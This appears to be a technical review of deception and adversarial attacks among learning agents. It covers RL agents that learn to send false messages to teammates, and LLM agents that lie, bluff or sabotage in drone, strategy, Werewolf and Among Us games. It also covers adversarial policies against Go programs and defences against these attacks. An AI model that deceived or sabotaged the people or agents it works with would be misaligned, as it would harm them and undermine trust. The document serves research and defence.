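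When the sender scores if the receiver misses, lying to a trusting receiver gives the sender a reward of 1 instead of 0. But the receiver can adapt by doing the opposite of what it hears, so lying helps the sender only until then. The sender then does better to tell the truth, and the cycle repeats, as in matching pennies. In equilibrium, each player's expected reward is ½ and the messages carry no information. If a message did make one place more likely than the other, the receiver could go there and find the food more than half the time, but the sender can always prevent this by choosing its messages at random.

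When the sender's reward does not depend on the receiver's choice, the sender gains nothing by lying or by telling the truth, so reward alone gives it no reason to learn either.

### When interests partly agree

Many senders and receivers want similar but not identical things. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this case in 1982. Suppose a department needs a budget θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the department knows θ. Head office wants to grant exactly θ, but the department wants slightly more, θ + b. If head office grants y, its loss is (y − θ)² and the department's is (y − θ − b)².

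Exact reports can't last if b is above zero. With b = 0.1, a department that needs 0.5 would report 0.6 to a trusting head office. Head office would learn to subtract 0.1, the department would add more, and so on. But the department can still report honestly if its messages are vaguer. Suppose it says "low" when it needs less than 0.3 and "high" when it needs more. Head office grants the average need in each case, 0.15 or 0.65. A department that needs exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both grants. Departments that need less prefer 0.15 and those that need more prefer 0.65, so none gains by lying. Head office's average loss is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 with no message.

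Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium of this game has the same form, in which the sender reveals only the interval that contains θ. The number of intervals N must satisfy

2bN(N − 1) < 1.

This allows seven intervals when b is 0.01, three when it is 0.05 and two when it is 0.1. When b is 0.25 or more, only one interval is left, which means babbling. Garrido-Merchán concludes that giving agents with conflicting rewards a wider channel will not make their communication more detailed, because the conflict limits the detail. But this limit applies only in equilibrium. A receiver that has stopped learning may still believe much more detailed messages, including false ones.

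A sender that can commit to a reporting rule in advance can also gain when the receiver fully understands its messages. Garrido-Merchán works through an example in which 30% of defendants are guilty and a judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. If the prosecutor's investigation reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones, a "guilty" report is correct half the time. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing the rule. The judge is right 70% of the time, the same as if they acquitted everyone, so the prosecutor gets all the benefit of the investigation. A deployed agent with a frozen policy that others can inspect has made a similar commitment.

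### A self-interested agent that learns to mislead its team

In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) tested whether an agent would learn to mislead its teammates if it was rewarded only for its own success. They used partially observable stochastic games on a grid. Each agent had its own reward, saw only its surroundings, and could exchange messages with agents within a fixed distance.

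The messages were lists of numbers with no meaning fixed in advance. Each agent had an encoder, a neural network that turned its observation into a message. A graph neural network, whose connections follow the communication links, then combined the messages that reached agent i:

x′ᵢ = Σₖ [SᵏX]ᵢ Hₖⁱ

Each row of X is one agent's message. The matrix S records which agents are in range of each other, and its power Sᵏ covers paths of k links, so messages can travel through intermediate agents. Hₖⁱ holds the weights that agent i has learned for messages from k links away. A further network turns the result into action probabilities. This channel is differentiable, so one can calculate how a small change in one agent's message would alter another agent's action probabilities.

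The whole team first trained to maximise the sum of its members' returns. Blumenkamp and Prorok then froze the team's networks, replaced one member with a self-interested agent, and trained only that agent. They changed its parameters in the direction

gⁿ = E[Σⱼ ∇ log πʲ(aʲ | z) Aⁿ(s)].

Here n is the self-interested agent, and πʲ(aʲ | z) is the probability that agent j takes action aʲ when the agents' observations are z. The advantage Aⁿ measures how much better agent n's return is than expected, and the gradient ∇ is with respect to agent n's parameters only.

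An ordinary policy gradient would include only the term for agent n's own action. This gradient also includes terms for its teammates' actions, because those actions depend on agent n's parameters through its messages. If a teammate turned left and agent n then earned more than expected, training adjusts agent n's messages to make the teammate more likely to turn left in that situation. The formula has no term that rewards lying or harm. Blumenkamp and Prorok proved that, under standard conditions, this method converges to a local maximum of the self-interested agent's return.

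They used three tasks:

- **Coverage.** Six agents explore a 24-by-24 grid with random obstacles. An agent earns 1 for entering a cell that no agent has visited.
- **Split coverage.** Six agents start in the left half of a 24-by-24 grid and must pass through a single gap to the right half, where all the rewards are.
- **Path planning.** Sixteen agents share a 12-by-12 grid laid out like a warehouse. Each earns 1 for every step it spends at its own goal, in episodes of 50 steps. Two agents cannot occupy the same cell, and they do not see each other's positions.

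The table gives the average return per agent over 100 test episodes. In the "silent" condition, the self-interested agent could not send messages to the others.

| Task | Fully cooperative team | Silent self-interested agent | Its teammates | Self-interested agent with messages | Its teammates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 67.1 | 45.5 | 58.6 | 103.7 | 45.6 |
| Split coverage | 52.9 | 27.6 | 47.5 | 90.9 | 34.8 |
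| Path planning | 29.1 | 17.8 | 28.0 | 37.7 | 8.9 |

Messages raised the self-interested agent's return by 128% in coverage, 229% in split coverage and 112% in path planning. Its teammates did worse than a cooperative team with no messages, which averaged 63.2, 38.9 and 22.4 in the three tasks.

The silent condition helps separate the effect of the messages from the effect of losing a cooperative teammate. In coverage, the teammates' average fell from 67.1 to 58.6 when a silent self-interested agent joined, and to 45.6 when that agent could send messages. In path planning, the silent agent made almost no difference, and nearly all the damage came from the messages.

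In the coverage tasks, the messages mostly moved reward from one agent to another. In split coverage, they raised the self-interested agent's reward by 63.3 and lowered the combined reward of its five teammates by 63.5. In path planning, they raised its reward by only 19.9 and lowered the combined reward of its 15 teammates by about 287. An agent with no incentive to cause harm can therefore lower others' reward by far more than it raises its own, because their losses do not enter its reward.

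### Evidence that the messages were false

The returns alone do not show that the self-interested agent lied, because the experiment compared its messages with silence, which removes useful true messages as well as false ones. Blumenkamp and Prorok therefore trained an interpreter, a network that reconstructs an agent's observation from its message. They trained it on 50,000 samples from cooperative agents, so it learned the team's code.

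The interpreter recovered what cooperative agents had seen much more accurately than what the self-interested agent had seen. In Blumenkamp and Prorok's examples, the cooperative agents' messages matched the cells they had covered or the goals they were heading for, while the self-interested agent's messages indicated false coverage and a false goal.

A poor reconstruction could also mean that the self-interested agent used a different code or sent meaningless numbers. Blumenkamp and Prorok obtained stronger evidence by training another interpreter on the output of the graph neural network, which reflects each agent's estimate of the area the whole team has covered. When the self-interested agent could send messages, these estimates contained false information, so the messages had changed its teammates' estimates.

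A control experiment removed the competition for cells by dividing the grid, with the self-interested agent alone in the left half and the cooperative agents in the right half. The agents could still exchange messages. With the same training method, the returns with and without the self-interested agent's messages no longer differed, as expected from the food example when the sender's reward does not depend on the receiver's choice. The difference reappeared when all the agents shared the right half.

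The main results apply to a team that cannot adapt. The frozen teammates are like the trusting receiver in the food example, and they recovered most of their losses once Blumenkamp and Prorok let them resume training. The self-interested agent also had white-box access to its teammates' networks during training, since calculating its gradient requires tracing the effect of a message through them. An outside agent would usually lack this access. In every task, the self-interested agent trained for at least twice as many steps as the team had, so the experiment does not show how quickly such an attack can emerge.

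### An attacker paid to harm the team

Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, studied an attacker that does not need access to the other agents' networks. It controls one team member's outgoing messages, while that member goes on acting as usual. The attacker sees the message m that the member intended to send and adds a change δ. Its reward is the negative of the team's reward, with a penalty proportional to

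(m − m′)²,

where m′ = m + δ is the altered message. The penalty makes the attack harder to notice. The attacker draws δ at random from a distribution and makes changes that hurt the team more likely, so it can learn from the team's rewards alone.

This attack is lying if the team member has turned against its team, and tampering if an intruder has taken over the member's transmitter. The calculation is the same in both cases.

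In one test, three predators hunted six prey on a small grid, and at least two predators had to act together to catch one. The attack reduced the team's return by 40% when failed catches carried no penalty and by 33% when they did. These figures understate what the attacker could do, because Xue and colleagues stopped its training when the return reached a preset level. In a traffic task, where cars had to cross junctions without colliding, the attack lowered the success rate from 99.9% to 87.2% on an easy map and from 94.9% to 88.8% on a hard one.

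At the start of training, when the changes were still random, the predators' return hardly fell. A team that copes with random noise in its messages may therefore still be vulnerable to messages chosen to mislead it.

### Deception among language-model agents

Several 2026 studies looked for deception among language-model agents. The experimenters set the agents' objectives in prompts, and the models did not learn from reward during the games. The results therefore show how a model responds to a described incentive, not how an agent learns to lie because lies earn reward. The studies also define deception differently, so their deception rates can't be compared to rank the models.

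Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a relay between two simulated drones that explored a grid whose cells were worth −1, 0, 1 or 2. In each round, a coordinator sent a list of target cells to the first drone, which could see the whole map. The second drone could not see the map and relied on the first drone's report. It chose a cell, and then the first drone chose from those left. Both drones' instructions were to maximise the team's score first and their own second.

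Over eight runs of four rounds each, 72 of the 128 reported values (56%) were false. The rate ranged from 37.5% to 75% across runs. Most often, the first drone reported a 2 as a 1 or a 1 as a 2.

In one round, the four cells were worth 0, 1, 2 and −1, and the first drone reported them as 0, 2, 0 and −1. The second drone chose the cell reported as 2, which was actually worth 1, and left the cell worth 2 for the first drone. The team scored 3, the most that two drones could get from those cells. With honest reports, the second drone would presumably have taken the 2 and the team's score would have been the same. The lie therefore served the first drone's secondary objective without harming its primary one.

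Some of the 72 false reports may be mistakes rather than strategy. In another round of the same run, the first drone reported a cell worth −1 as a 1, which could have sent its partner to a hazard and lowered the team's score. Huang and colleagues did not run the test without the individual objective, so the overall rate does not show how many false reports that objective caused.

Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, compared what agents said they would do with what they did. Twenty copies of GPT-5 mini managed industry, armies and a shared natural resource, and could attack neighbours to take their industry. In some runs, each agent announced whether it would attack on the next turn, and whom. Bhandary and colleagues counted an announcement as a lie if the agent then did something else. They collected about 18,700 announcements and the actions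 that followed.

The lie rate was 44% when the prompt did not mention lying and 65% when it allowed lying. Most of the increase came from diversions, in which an agent named one target and attacked another. These rose from 17% to 34% of announcements. Agents also bluffed by announcing attacks that they did not make. They rarely promised peace and then attacked, doing so in 0.4% to 2% of announcements. Because the last figures are shares of all announcements, they do not show how often agents broke promises of peace.

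Some of these "lies" may have been honest plans that changed. The state of the game changed between an announcement and the next attack, so an agent might have had good reasons to choose a new target. Announcements can also be useful even if they are often false. An agent with five neighbours has six options, including peace, so an announcement that comes true 35% of the time may still help its receivers predict what the agent will do.

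Bhandary and colleagues also ran the game without announcements. The shared resource ran out in 40% of those runs, compared with 7% of runs with announcements, so even an unreliable channel can help preserve a shared resource. However, with announcements the proportion of agents that survived was lower, at 35% instead of 65%, and there were slightly more attacks.

### Self-interest and sabotage in social deduction games

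In social deduction games, some players have secret roles and the others try to identify them through discussion. Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026), in *Even More Deception*, used the game Werewolf to compare self-interest with intent to harm. Two werewolves tried to eliminate six villagers without being discovered, and the players voted each day to exile a suspect. Two of the villagers had special roles: the Seer could learn another player's role each night, and the Doctor could protect one player.

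Fauchard and colleagues changed one player's prompt, but not its role, so that the player pursued its team's victory, its own survival, or the opposing team's victory. They tested four language models, with 30 games for each combination of model, role and objective.

When every player supported its own team, the villagers won about 71% of games. A villager that cared only about surviving lowered this win rate by 13.75 percentage points on average, although few of the individual reductions were statistically significant. A villager that wanted the werewolves to win lowered it more, especially when that villager was the Seer, where the largest reduction was 57 points.

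The self-interested players often did harm by withholding information or help. The Seer revealed its role in 36% of its statements when it supported the team, but in only 20% when its goal was survival. The Doctor running on Qwen 3.5 protected itself 38% of the time when it was self-interested, compared with 6% when it supported the team. Because the Doctor's change in behaviour has nothing to do with messages, a fall in the villagers' win rate cannot measure how much harm a player did by talking.

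The players' public statements gave little sign of the changed objectives. Fauchard and colleagues grouped texts by meaning and found that private reasoning written under different objectives usually fell into separate groups, while the public statements overlapped. Votes changed markedly when a player wanted its team to lose. The other players, who could not see the reasoning or the private votes, mostly failed to identify the changed player, even when the experimenters asked them to look for one. The researchers did not check whether individual statements were true, so they did not measure how often players lied.

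Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, examined the wording of statements in 1,100 games of Among Us, in which secret impostors try to eliminate a crew. All the players ran on Llama 3.2, and another language model, Gemini, classified their statements. Of those it labelled deceptive, 91.2% were equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal language, and 2.2% were outright falsehoods.

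These proportions depend heavily on the classifier. A vague statement may come from an impostor who is hiding something or from an innocent player who saw very little. On a sample of 50 statements, Gemini agreed with human judgements 86% of the time, but the two human judges agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

Games with more ejections contained more deceptive statements, with a correlation of 0.57 for equivocation. Milkowski and Weninger interpret this as a response to social pressure. But a game with more ejections also has more meetings, and so more statements of every kind. The number of deceptive statements did not predict which side won.

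### Testing a sender

A false message may be a lie, a mistake or part of an unfamiliar code. Likewise, the receivers may do badly for reasons that have nothing to do with messages. To distinguish these cases, an evaluator can freeze the receivers, train the sender on its own reward, and then proceed as follows:

1. Measure the returns of both the sender and the receivers with the channel on and off.
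2. Compare the messages with what the sender had observed.
3. Remove the conflict of interest, retrain the sender and repeat the measurements.

The food example shows what to look for. The table assumes a receiver that trusts the sender, and gives the sender's return first.

| Sender's reward | Channel off | Channel on, trained sender | True messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the receiver finds the food | ½, ½ | 1, 1 | All |
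| 1 if the receiver misses the food | ½, ½ | 1, 0 | None |
| 1 whatever the receiver does | 1, ½ | 1, anything from 0 to 1 | Any proportion |

The sender's return alone cannot reveal a lie, because it rises from ½ to 1 in both of the first two rows. The receiver's return distinguishes the two games, because it rises to 1 in the shared game and falls to 0 in the opposed one.

Receivers that trained with messages may behave strangely when the channel is turned off, just as a runner in You Shall Not Pass played worse against a normal blocker when it could not see its opponent. The evaluator can instead replace each message with one recorded in a different episode, so that the receivers get familiar input with no information about the current situation. A sender that always tells the truth is also worth testing, because in the opposed game lying gains the sender ½ compared with silence but 1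 compared with honesty.

The evaluator should compare messages with what the sender knew at the time, since a sender that passes on a faulty sensor reading is mistaken but not lying. If the messages are lists of numbers, this requires an interpreter trained on messages from honest senders. Listing what the sender knew but left out will also reveal harm caused by withholding information, as when the Seer kept its role secret.

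Garrido-Merchán describes two further checks, which test whether messages vary with the sender's private information and whether the receivers' actions vary with the messages. Both are needed to show that agents are using a channel, but neither detects lying. If a sender always names the wrong place, anyone who knows to reverse the message learns as much about the food's location as they would from an honest sender.

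Experimenters can remove the conflict of interest by making the sender's reward independent of the receivers, as Blumenkamp and Prorok did by dividing the grid. Messages should then no longer raise the sender's return, but the sender may keep sending false ones because it has no reason to avoid them. Giving the sender and receivers a shared reward is a stricter test, since false messages that mislead the receivers then lower the sender's return too. If false messages persist after enough training, the cause is probably a mistake or a failure to learn the receivers' code.

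The same test works for agents that take their objectives from a prompt. For the drones, the evaluator could delete the instruction to maximise individual scores and rerun the game. If about half of the reported values were still false, that instruction could not be the main cause of the false reports.

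## Defending trained agents and checking the defence

The usual way to defend an agent is to train it further against an adversary that beats it. The agent soon stops losing to that adversary, but an attacker can train a new one against the improved policy. Results against the old adversary are therefore weak evidence that the defence works, and an evaluator should judge it by how much the defended agent loses to a new adversary trained against it.

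Matching pennies shows how misleading those results can be. Suppose the victim gains 1 when the coins match, loses 1 when they don't, and shows heads with probability 0.8. An adversary that always shows tails gains 0.6 per round on average. If the victim trains against this adversary, it learns to always show tails and wins every round. A new adversary can then win every round by always showing heads. The victim's average result against the old adversary has improved from −0.6 to 1, but its worst case has fallen from −0.6 to −1.

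### Fine-tuning the victim

Gleave and colleagues tried this defence in You Shall Not Pass, on the runner that fell over when it saw an adversary lying on the ground. They fine-tuned the runner, continuing its training from where it had stopped. One version trained against only the adversary, and another against either the adversary or the normal blocker, chosen at random for each episode. The adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10% against both versions.

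The runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. The runner trained against mixed opponents did better, but the normal blocker still beat it in 57% of games, up from 48% before the defence.

The experimenters then trained new adversaries against the two fine-tuned runners. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first adversary had, and they beat the original runner too. They won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the first adversary had never touched it. Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning protects against confusion and leaves the attacker only physical interference. They may be right, but training settles on whatever attack it finds, so some confusing postures may remain effective.

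Peng and colleagues trained bystanders to disrupt other agents and also tested countermeasures. They report that robustness gained by retraining collapses when the attackers retrain too and the density of adversarial agents changes. They add that defences that filter noise or detect altered inputs work only against direct manipulation, and bystanders can disrupt other agents without it.

### Three defences for Go programs

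Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that new adversaries defeated all three defences they studied, even though Go should be a favourable game for building a robust agent. The best programs are far stronger than any human, and each turn offers a limited set of legal moves. Because the game is strictly competitive, guarding against the worst opponent need not weaken play against ordinary ones. There was also an obvious weakness to repair, the cyclic attack on KataGo, which even novices can learn to avoid.

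#### Hand-made positions

KataGo's developer had already introduced one defence. From December 2022, 0.08% of the program's self-play games started from hand-made positions based on the cyclic attack. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more variants. KataGo learned to beat the original cyclic adversary every time, but after Tseng and colleagues fine-tuned that adversary against the defended program, it won 92% of games. The fine-tuning used 8% as much computing power as the defence.

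The results depend on how far KataGo searches. The table covers successive versions of the program, the first of which Wang and colleagues had already tested.

| Version of KataGo | Type of attack | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's computing power, relative to KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
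| December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The percentages in the last column cover everything that went into each program, including the networks the adversaries started from. They do not measure the attack relative to the defence alone, which used only a tiny share of KataGo's games.

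The gift attack was new, and it exploited a quite different kind of mistake that KataGo's earlier training had not fixed. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo then needs to take one stone back but cannot, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position, and a group that the adversary had lost comes back to life. KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule, and the gift would not help KataGo even without the rule.

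#### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The next step is to repeat the process until no attacks are left. Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training a victim against the latest adversary and training an adversary against the latest victim. The victim played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill.

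Each victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits against its training adversary. The experimenters then tested the final victim against the last adversary in the series and two others they had trained separately.

| Opponent of the final victim | Victim's visits per move | Opponent's win rate | Opponent's computing power, relative to the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last adversary of the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
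| Last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| First separate adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| First separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Second separate adversary | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Undefended KataGo | 4,096 | 66% | 77% |

The defence gave partial protection. Both separate adversaries did badly once the victim searched further, whereas the cyclic adversary had still done well when the original KataGo searched further. The defence also seems to have made the victim somewhat weaker at ordinary play, since the final victim lost about two-thirds of its games to the undefended program it had started from.

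The first separate adversary started from a network that had not yet learned the cyclic attack and never played against the intermediate victims, but it still arrived at a cyclic attack, as did all the adversaries in the series. Their attacks differed mainly in the size and position of the loop and in the stones inside it. A human can answer every variant the same way, by capturing the inner group before the loop is captured, but the victims had to learn each variant almost separately.

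A failed attack was also poor evidence that an agent was safe. Three of the intermediate victims appeared to resist well against the adversaries trained to beat them, but the last adversary in the series beat all three, even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had failed because they got stuck during training.

Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the victims to resist them. Defending against a known attack therefore takes fairly little computation, and a faster way of generating varied attacks might make this defence more effective. Nobody yet knows how many variants a program would need to train against before it learned the general pattern.

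#### A different network

KataGo and the other vulnerable programs use convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. This could explain the weakness, since a rule for judging small groups from local information might fail on a large loop. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program learned entirely from its own games and won two of three games against professionals. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes it as just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits per move.

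Without further training, the original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of games against this program at 512 visits. After fine-tuning, it won 78% even when the program had 65,536 visits. Including its earlier training, the adversary had used more than four times as much computing power as the transformer program. The experiment rules out convolutional networks as the sole cause of the weakness, although a much deeper transformer might behave differently.

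Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play causes the weakness to the cyclic attack. An agent that plays only against copies of itself may have little incentive to explore unusual positions, and both copies can keep misjudging a group in the same way. This would explain why programs with different networks share the weakness. The evidence is indirect, because every program they tested learned by self-play. They suggest trying population methods such as PSRO, which might discover the cyclic attack during training. But PSRO does not guarantee robust agents, since exploiters easily beat its individual policies in Street Fighter II.

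### Three measures of robustness

A win rate does not show how hard an attack was to find or whether a competent player could have avoided the loss, so Tseng and colleagues propose three measures.

An agent is human-robust if it makes no serious mistakes that an ordinary skilled person would avoid. To test this, imagine an observer who knows where the agent will go wrong and hands that decision to a person who has no hindsight. If people in that position would consistently and deliberately do much better than the agent, it is not human-robust. None of the defended Go programs passes this test, because an amateur can find the right reply to these attacks almost every time.

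Training-compute robustness measures how much an attacker must spend. For an agent π, it is

the least computing power needed to train an adversary that beats π in at least a fraction 1 − p of games,

where the adversary may use no more computing power per move than π does. With p = ½, this can never exceed the cost of training π itself, because a copy of π wins half its games. Any successful attack gives an upper limit. For example, the first separate adversary in the nine-round experiment cost 1,401 days on a graphics processor, compared with 28,296 for the final victim. The victim's robustness at 512 visits is therefore at most 5% of its own cost, and a cleverer attack could lower this figure further.

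Inference-compute robustness measures how quickly an agent's results against an adversary improve as the agent uses more inference compute. Tseng and colleagues compare this rate with the agent's rate of improvement against a copy of itself whose compute stays fixed. By this standard, the final victim is fairly robust to the first separate adversary, which nearly stopped winning when the victim used 4,096 visits. The victim still fails the other two tests against that adversary, so evaluators need more than one measure.

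Strength in ordinary play cannot replace any of these measures. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compared agents that were closely matched when they played each other at the card game Legends of Code and Magic. When a new agent trained against each of them, their results differed by 28 points, and the paper credits its search method with the improvement. The test used only one training run per defence, so some of the gap could be due to chance.

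### A defence with a proof

Each new attack can overturn a defence that has only test results behind it. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, offer a training method that provably approaches the most robust policy possible. They also let the attacker have only partial control of an agent, as when a hijacked drone sometimes follows its old program. At each step the agent's action probabilities are

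πα = (1 − ε)π̂ + επ̃,

where π̂ is the agent's normal policy, π̃ is the attacker's, and ε is the probability that the attacker is in control.

A small ε limits the damage. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the victim's return changes by at most

2ε / (1 − γ)².

This limit is often too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 it is 20, although no return in such a game can exceed 10. At this discount factor, the limit is informative only if ε is below 0.05. In the forager game, a partner that takes only 10% of the time more than halves a waiting forager's return, which shows that partial control can also do great harm when mistakes are permanent.

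Assuming that the attacker has only partial control can also make the defence less pessimistic. Against a fully hostile partner, the forager's most robust policy is always to take. But if the attacker controls the partner only with probability ε, and the partner otherwise waits, waiting remains the most robust policy until ε exceeds about 0.46. A designer can therefore guard against occasional hijacking without giving up cooperation.

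#### Why the attacker must learn faster

If victim and attacker learn at the same speed, they may chase each other in circles, as learners do in matching pennies. The method of Liu and colleagues avoids this with two steps per round:

1. The attacker finds its best response to the victim's current policy.
2. The victim takes one small step that improves its return against that response.

So the victim always learns from something close to its worst case. Finding a full best response every round takes a lot of computation, so a less demanding version has both sides take single steps but gives the attacker a much higher learning rate.

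Liu and colleagues proved that both versions bring the victim's worst-case return, averaged over training, within any chosen margin δ of the best possible. For the version with full best responses, the number of rounds needed grows in proportion to 1/δ² and polynomially with the number of states, the number of actions and 1/(1 − γ).

#### What the proof assumes

The proof covers policies that store separate action probabilities for every state. This is practical for Littman's soccer game, but not for Go or for a robot with a camera, which need neural networks.

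The number of rounds also depends on a mismatch coefficient, which compares how often play reaches each state with how often it starts there. If play almost never starts in important states, the coefficient can become so large that the guarantee has no practical value. Liu and colleagues also assume a single attacker, or a group that acts as one, and leave several attackers with separate interests to future work. The guarantee concerns the average over training, so the basic method picks a policy at random from the whole run instead of keeping the last one. Liu and colleagues note that a modified method could extend the guarantee to the last policy.

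The first test of the method used Kuhn poker, a three-card game in which worst-case losses can be computed exactly. The version with full best responses learned fastest and was the least exploitable at the end. The version that needed less computation did nearly as well when the attacker learned fast enough, and both versions did better than training the players at equal speeds.

They also tried the version that needs less computation in a simulated sumo contest between robots. After training, they froze the victim and trained a new attacker against it. This attacker did worse than attackers trained against victims from ordinary self-play, fictitious play or training at equal speeds. This is a fair test of the defence, but the proof does not apply to it because the policies were neural networks and nobody could compute an exact best response. A method that works well in one large game may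 fail in another, as training at two speeds did in Street Fighter II.

Liu and colleagues also found that, at the same win rate, an attacker with partial control changed what the victim observed much less than an attacker with full control did. A monitor that looks for unusual observations could easily miss the attacker with partial control.

### Defences against false messages

A receiver can defend itself by changing how it responds to messages, but a liar can then change its messages, as in the earlier game of hidden food. Here too, a defence should be tested against a liar that has retrained to beat it.

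#### Letting the team adapt

Blumenkamp and Prorok first trained a self-interested agent to mislead a frozen team, then resumed the team's training. The table gives average returns per agent before and after the team adapted.

| Task | Team before | Team after | Liar before | Liar after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 45.6 | 60.8 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Split coverage | 34.8 | 50.8 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
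| Path planning | 8.9 | 27.1 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

After adapting, the team did about as well as it had with a self-interested agent that could not send messages. The agent that sent false messages did worse than the silent one in every task, perhaps because its movements still relied on teammates acting on those messages.

Blumenkamp and Prorok did not retrain the liar afterwards and left joint training of both sides to future work. The experiment therefore shows that a team can recover from one particular liar, but not that the team has become harder to deceive.

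#### Repairing suspicious messages

Xue and colleagues placed a filter between senders and receivers. A detector network estimates the probability that each message is malicious, and a reconstructor network replaces suspicious messages with an estimate of the original. During training, the experimenters know which messages the attacker has altered, so they can train the detector on correct labels. They train the reconstructor to reduce the squared difference between its output and the unaltered message.

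The filter worked well against the attacker it had trained on. It raised the success rate under attack from 87.2% to 96.4% in the easy version of the traffic task. The predator team also recovered almost all of its lost return.

Xue and colleagues then froze the filter and retrained the attacker. The predators' return fell by about 30% when failed catches carried no penalty and by about 20% when they did. The original attack had reduced it by 40% and 33% respectively, which means much of the filter's protection disappeared once the attacker could adapt.

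To fix this, they trained populations of filters and attackers with PSRO, which raised the team's expected return from 40.7 to 41.8 without the penalty and from 31.9 to 35.4 with it. The gains are modest, and because they are averages, they do not measure how far a new attacker could reduce the finished population's return.

#### Voting among messages

*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) presents a defence that does not need to identify which messages are false. It assumes only that fewer than half of the messages an agent receives are false, and the attacker may change those messages in any way.

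During training, the agent sees only k of its messages at each step, chosen at random. After training, it works out which action it would choose from each possible group of k messages, then takes the one it chooses most often. If actions are continuous, such as a speed, it takes the median of those choices.

Suppose an agent receives nine messages, two of them false, and k is 2. Of the 36 possible pairs, 21 contain only honest messages and 15 contain at least one false one. If an action gets 16 votes or more, at least one honest pair must have voted for it. The agent can check this condition at every step without knowing which messages are false.

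When the condition holds throughout, the agent's return is at least the lowest it could have earned by relying on honest groups of k messages. This guarantee covers every possible liar, so a designer who is sure of the conditions does not need to search for new adversaries within those conditions.

For continuous actions, the guarantee requires more than half of the groups to be honest, which is also true here. The median then lies between actions that honest groups recommend. If some recommend driving at 40 miles per hour and others at 50, a speed in between is probably safe. But if some recommend steering left around an obstacle and others steering right, the median could be to drive straight into it.

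A larger k lets the agent combine more information but also makes the agent easier to mislead. With k = 3 in the same example, only 35 of the 84 groups would be honest, which is fewer than half. With k = 1, most groups would be honest even with four liars among the nine senders, but the agent could never combine facts from different messages. The method cannot protect an agent that has only one sender, since a single false message is then a majority.

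Sun and colleagues tested the defence against attackers that learned to minimise the defended agent's reward. In a food-collecting task with nine agents and an inventory task with ten, one or two false messages made little difference to the defended agents. With three, the guarantee no longer applied, but the defended agents still did better than undefended ones. Agents given ordinary adversarial training were no more robust than undefended agents. Under the strongest attacks, undefended agents sometimes did worse than agents that received no messages.

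#### Weighing each message

In *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) object that voting suppresses information known to only one sender. They found that Sun and colleagues' method performed poorly in their tests when nobody attacked. They propose that an agent instead judge each message against what it already knows. For example, an agent that has searched a location and found nothing has good reason to doubt a message that places the target there.

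The agent first scores each action using its own observations. Each message then raises or lowers these scores in proportion to a weight between 0 and 1. A separate network sets this weight by estimating how reliable the message is. That network learns from labelled examples, in which a message counts as reliable if it favours the action the agent would have chosen without an attack.

This method had the best overall results in three tasks under four kinds of attack, but the attacks were random noise and changes calculated separately for each message. The method was not tested against an attacker trained over whole episodes to gain the defended agent's trust and send it false messages, which is the kind of attack that Xue and colleagues' filter failed to stop.

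The comparison also put the voting method at a disadvantage. Its guarantee allows for only one false message among the four that each of the five agents could receive. At the highest attack rate, each message had a 30% chance of being altered. If these chances were independent, two or more of the four messages were false about 35% of the time, and the guarantee did not apply in those cases.

Other recent work defends a team's coordination. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that earlier methods mostly prepare agents for attacks that lower their expected returns and neglect attacks on the interactions between agents. They train the team against an adversary that disturbs observations and actions to impede coordination. They report better results than earlier methods under a variety of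 attacks and when some agents are missing. Testing with missing agents is useful because it shows whether the team can cope with disruption that was not designed to resemble the training attacks.

### A checklist for evaluating a defence

1. **Performance with normal partners and opponents.** Compare the agent before and after the defence, and let the two versions play each other if the game allows it. An agent can resist an adversary by forgetting how to do its job.
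2. **Loss to a fresh adversary.** Freeze the defended agent and train several new adversaries against it from different starting points. Report the worst result, and vary how long the agent can think. In a cooperative task, also use adversaries that have to pursue their own reward, because one bent on sabotage can make any partner fail.
3. **Computing power on each side.** Report the cost of the defence, of the agent's whole training and of the attack, including any networks that the attacker started from. If no attack succeeds, state how much computing power went into the search.
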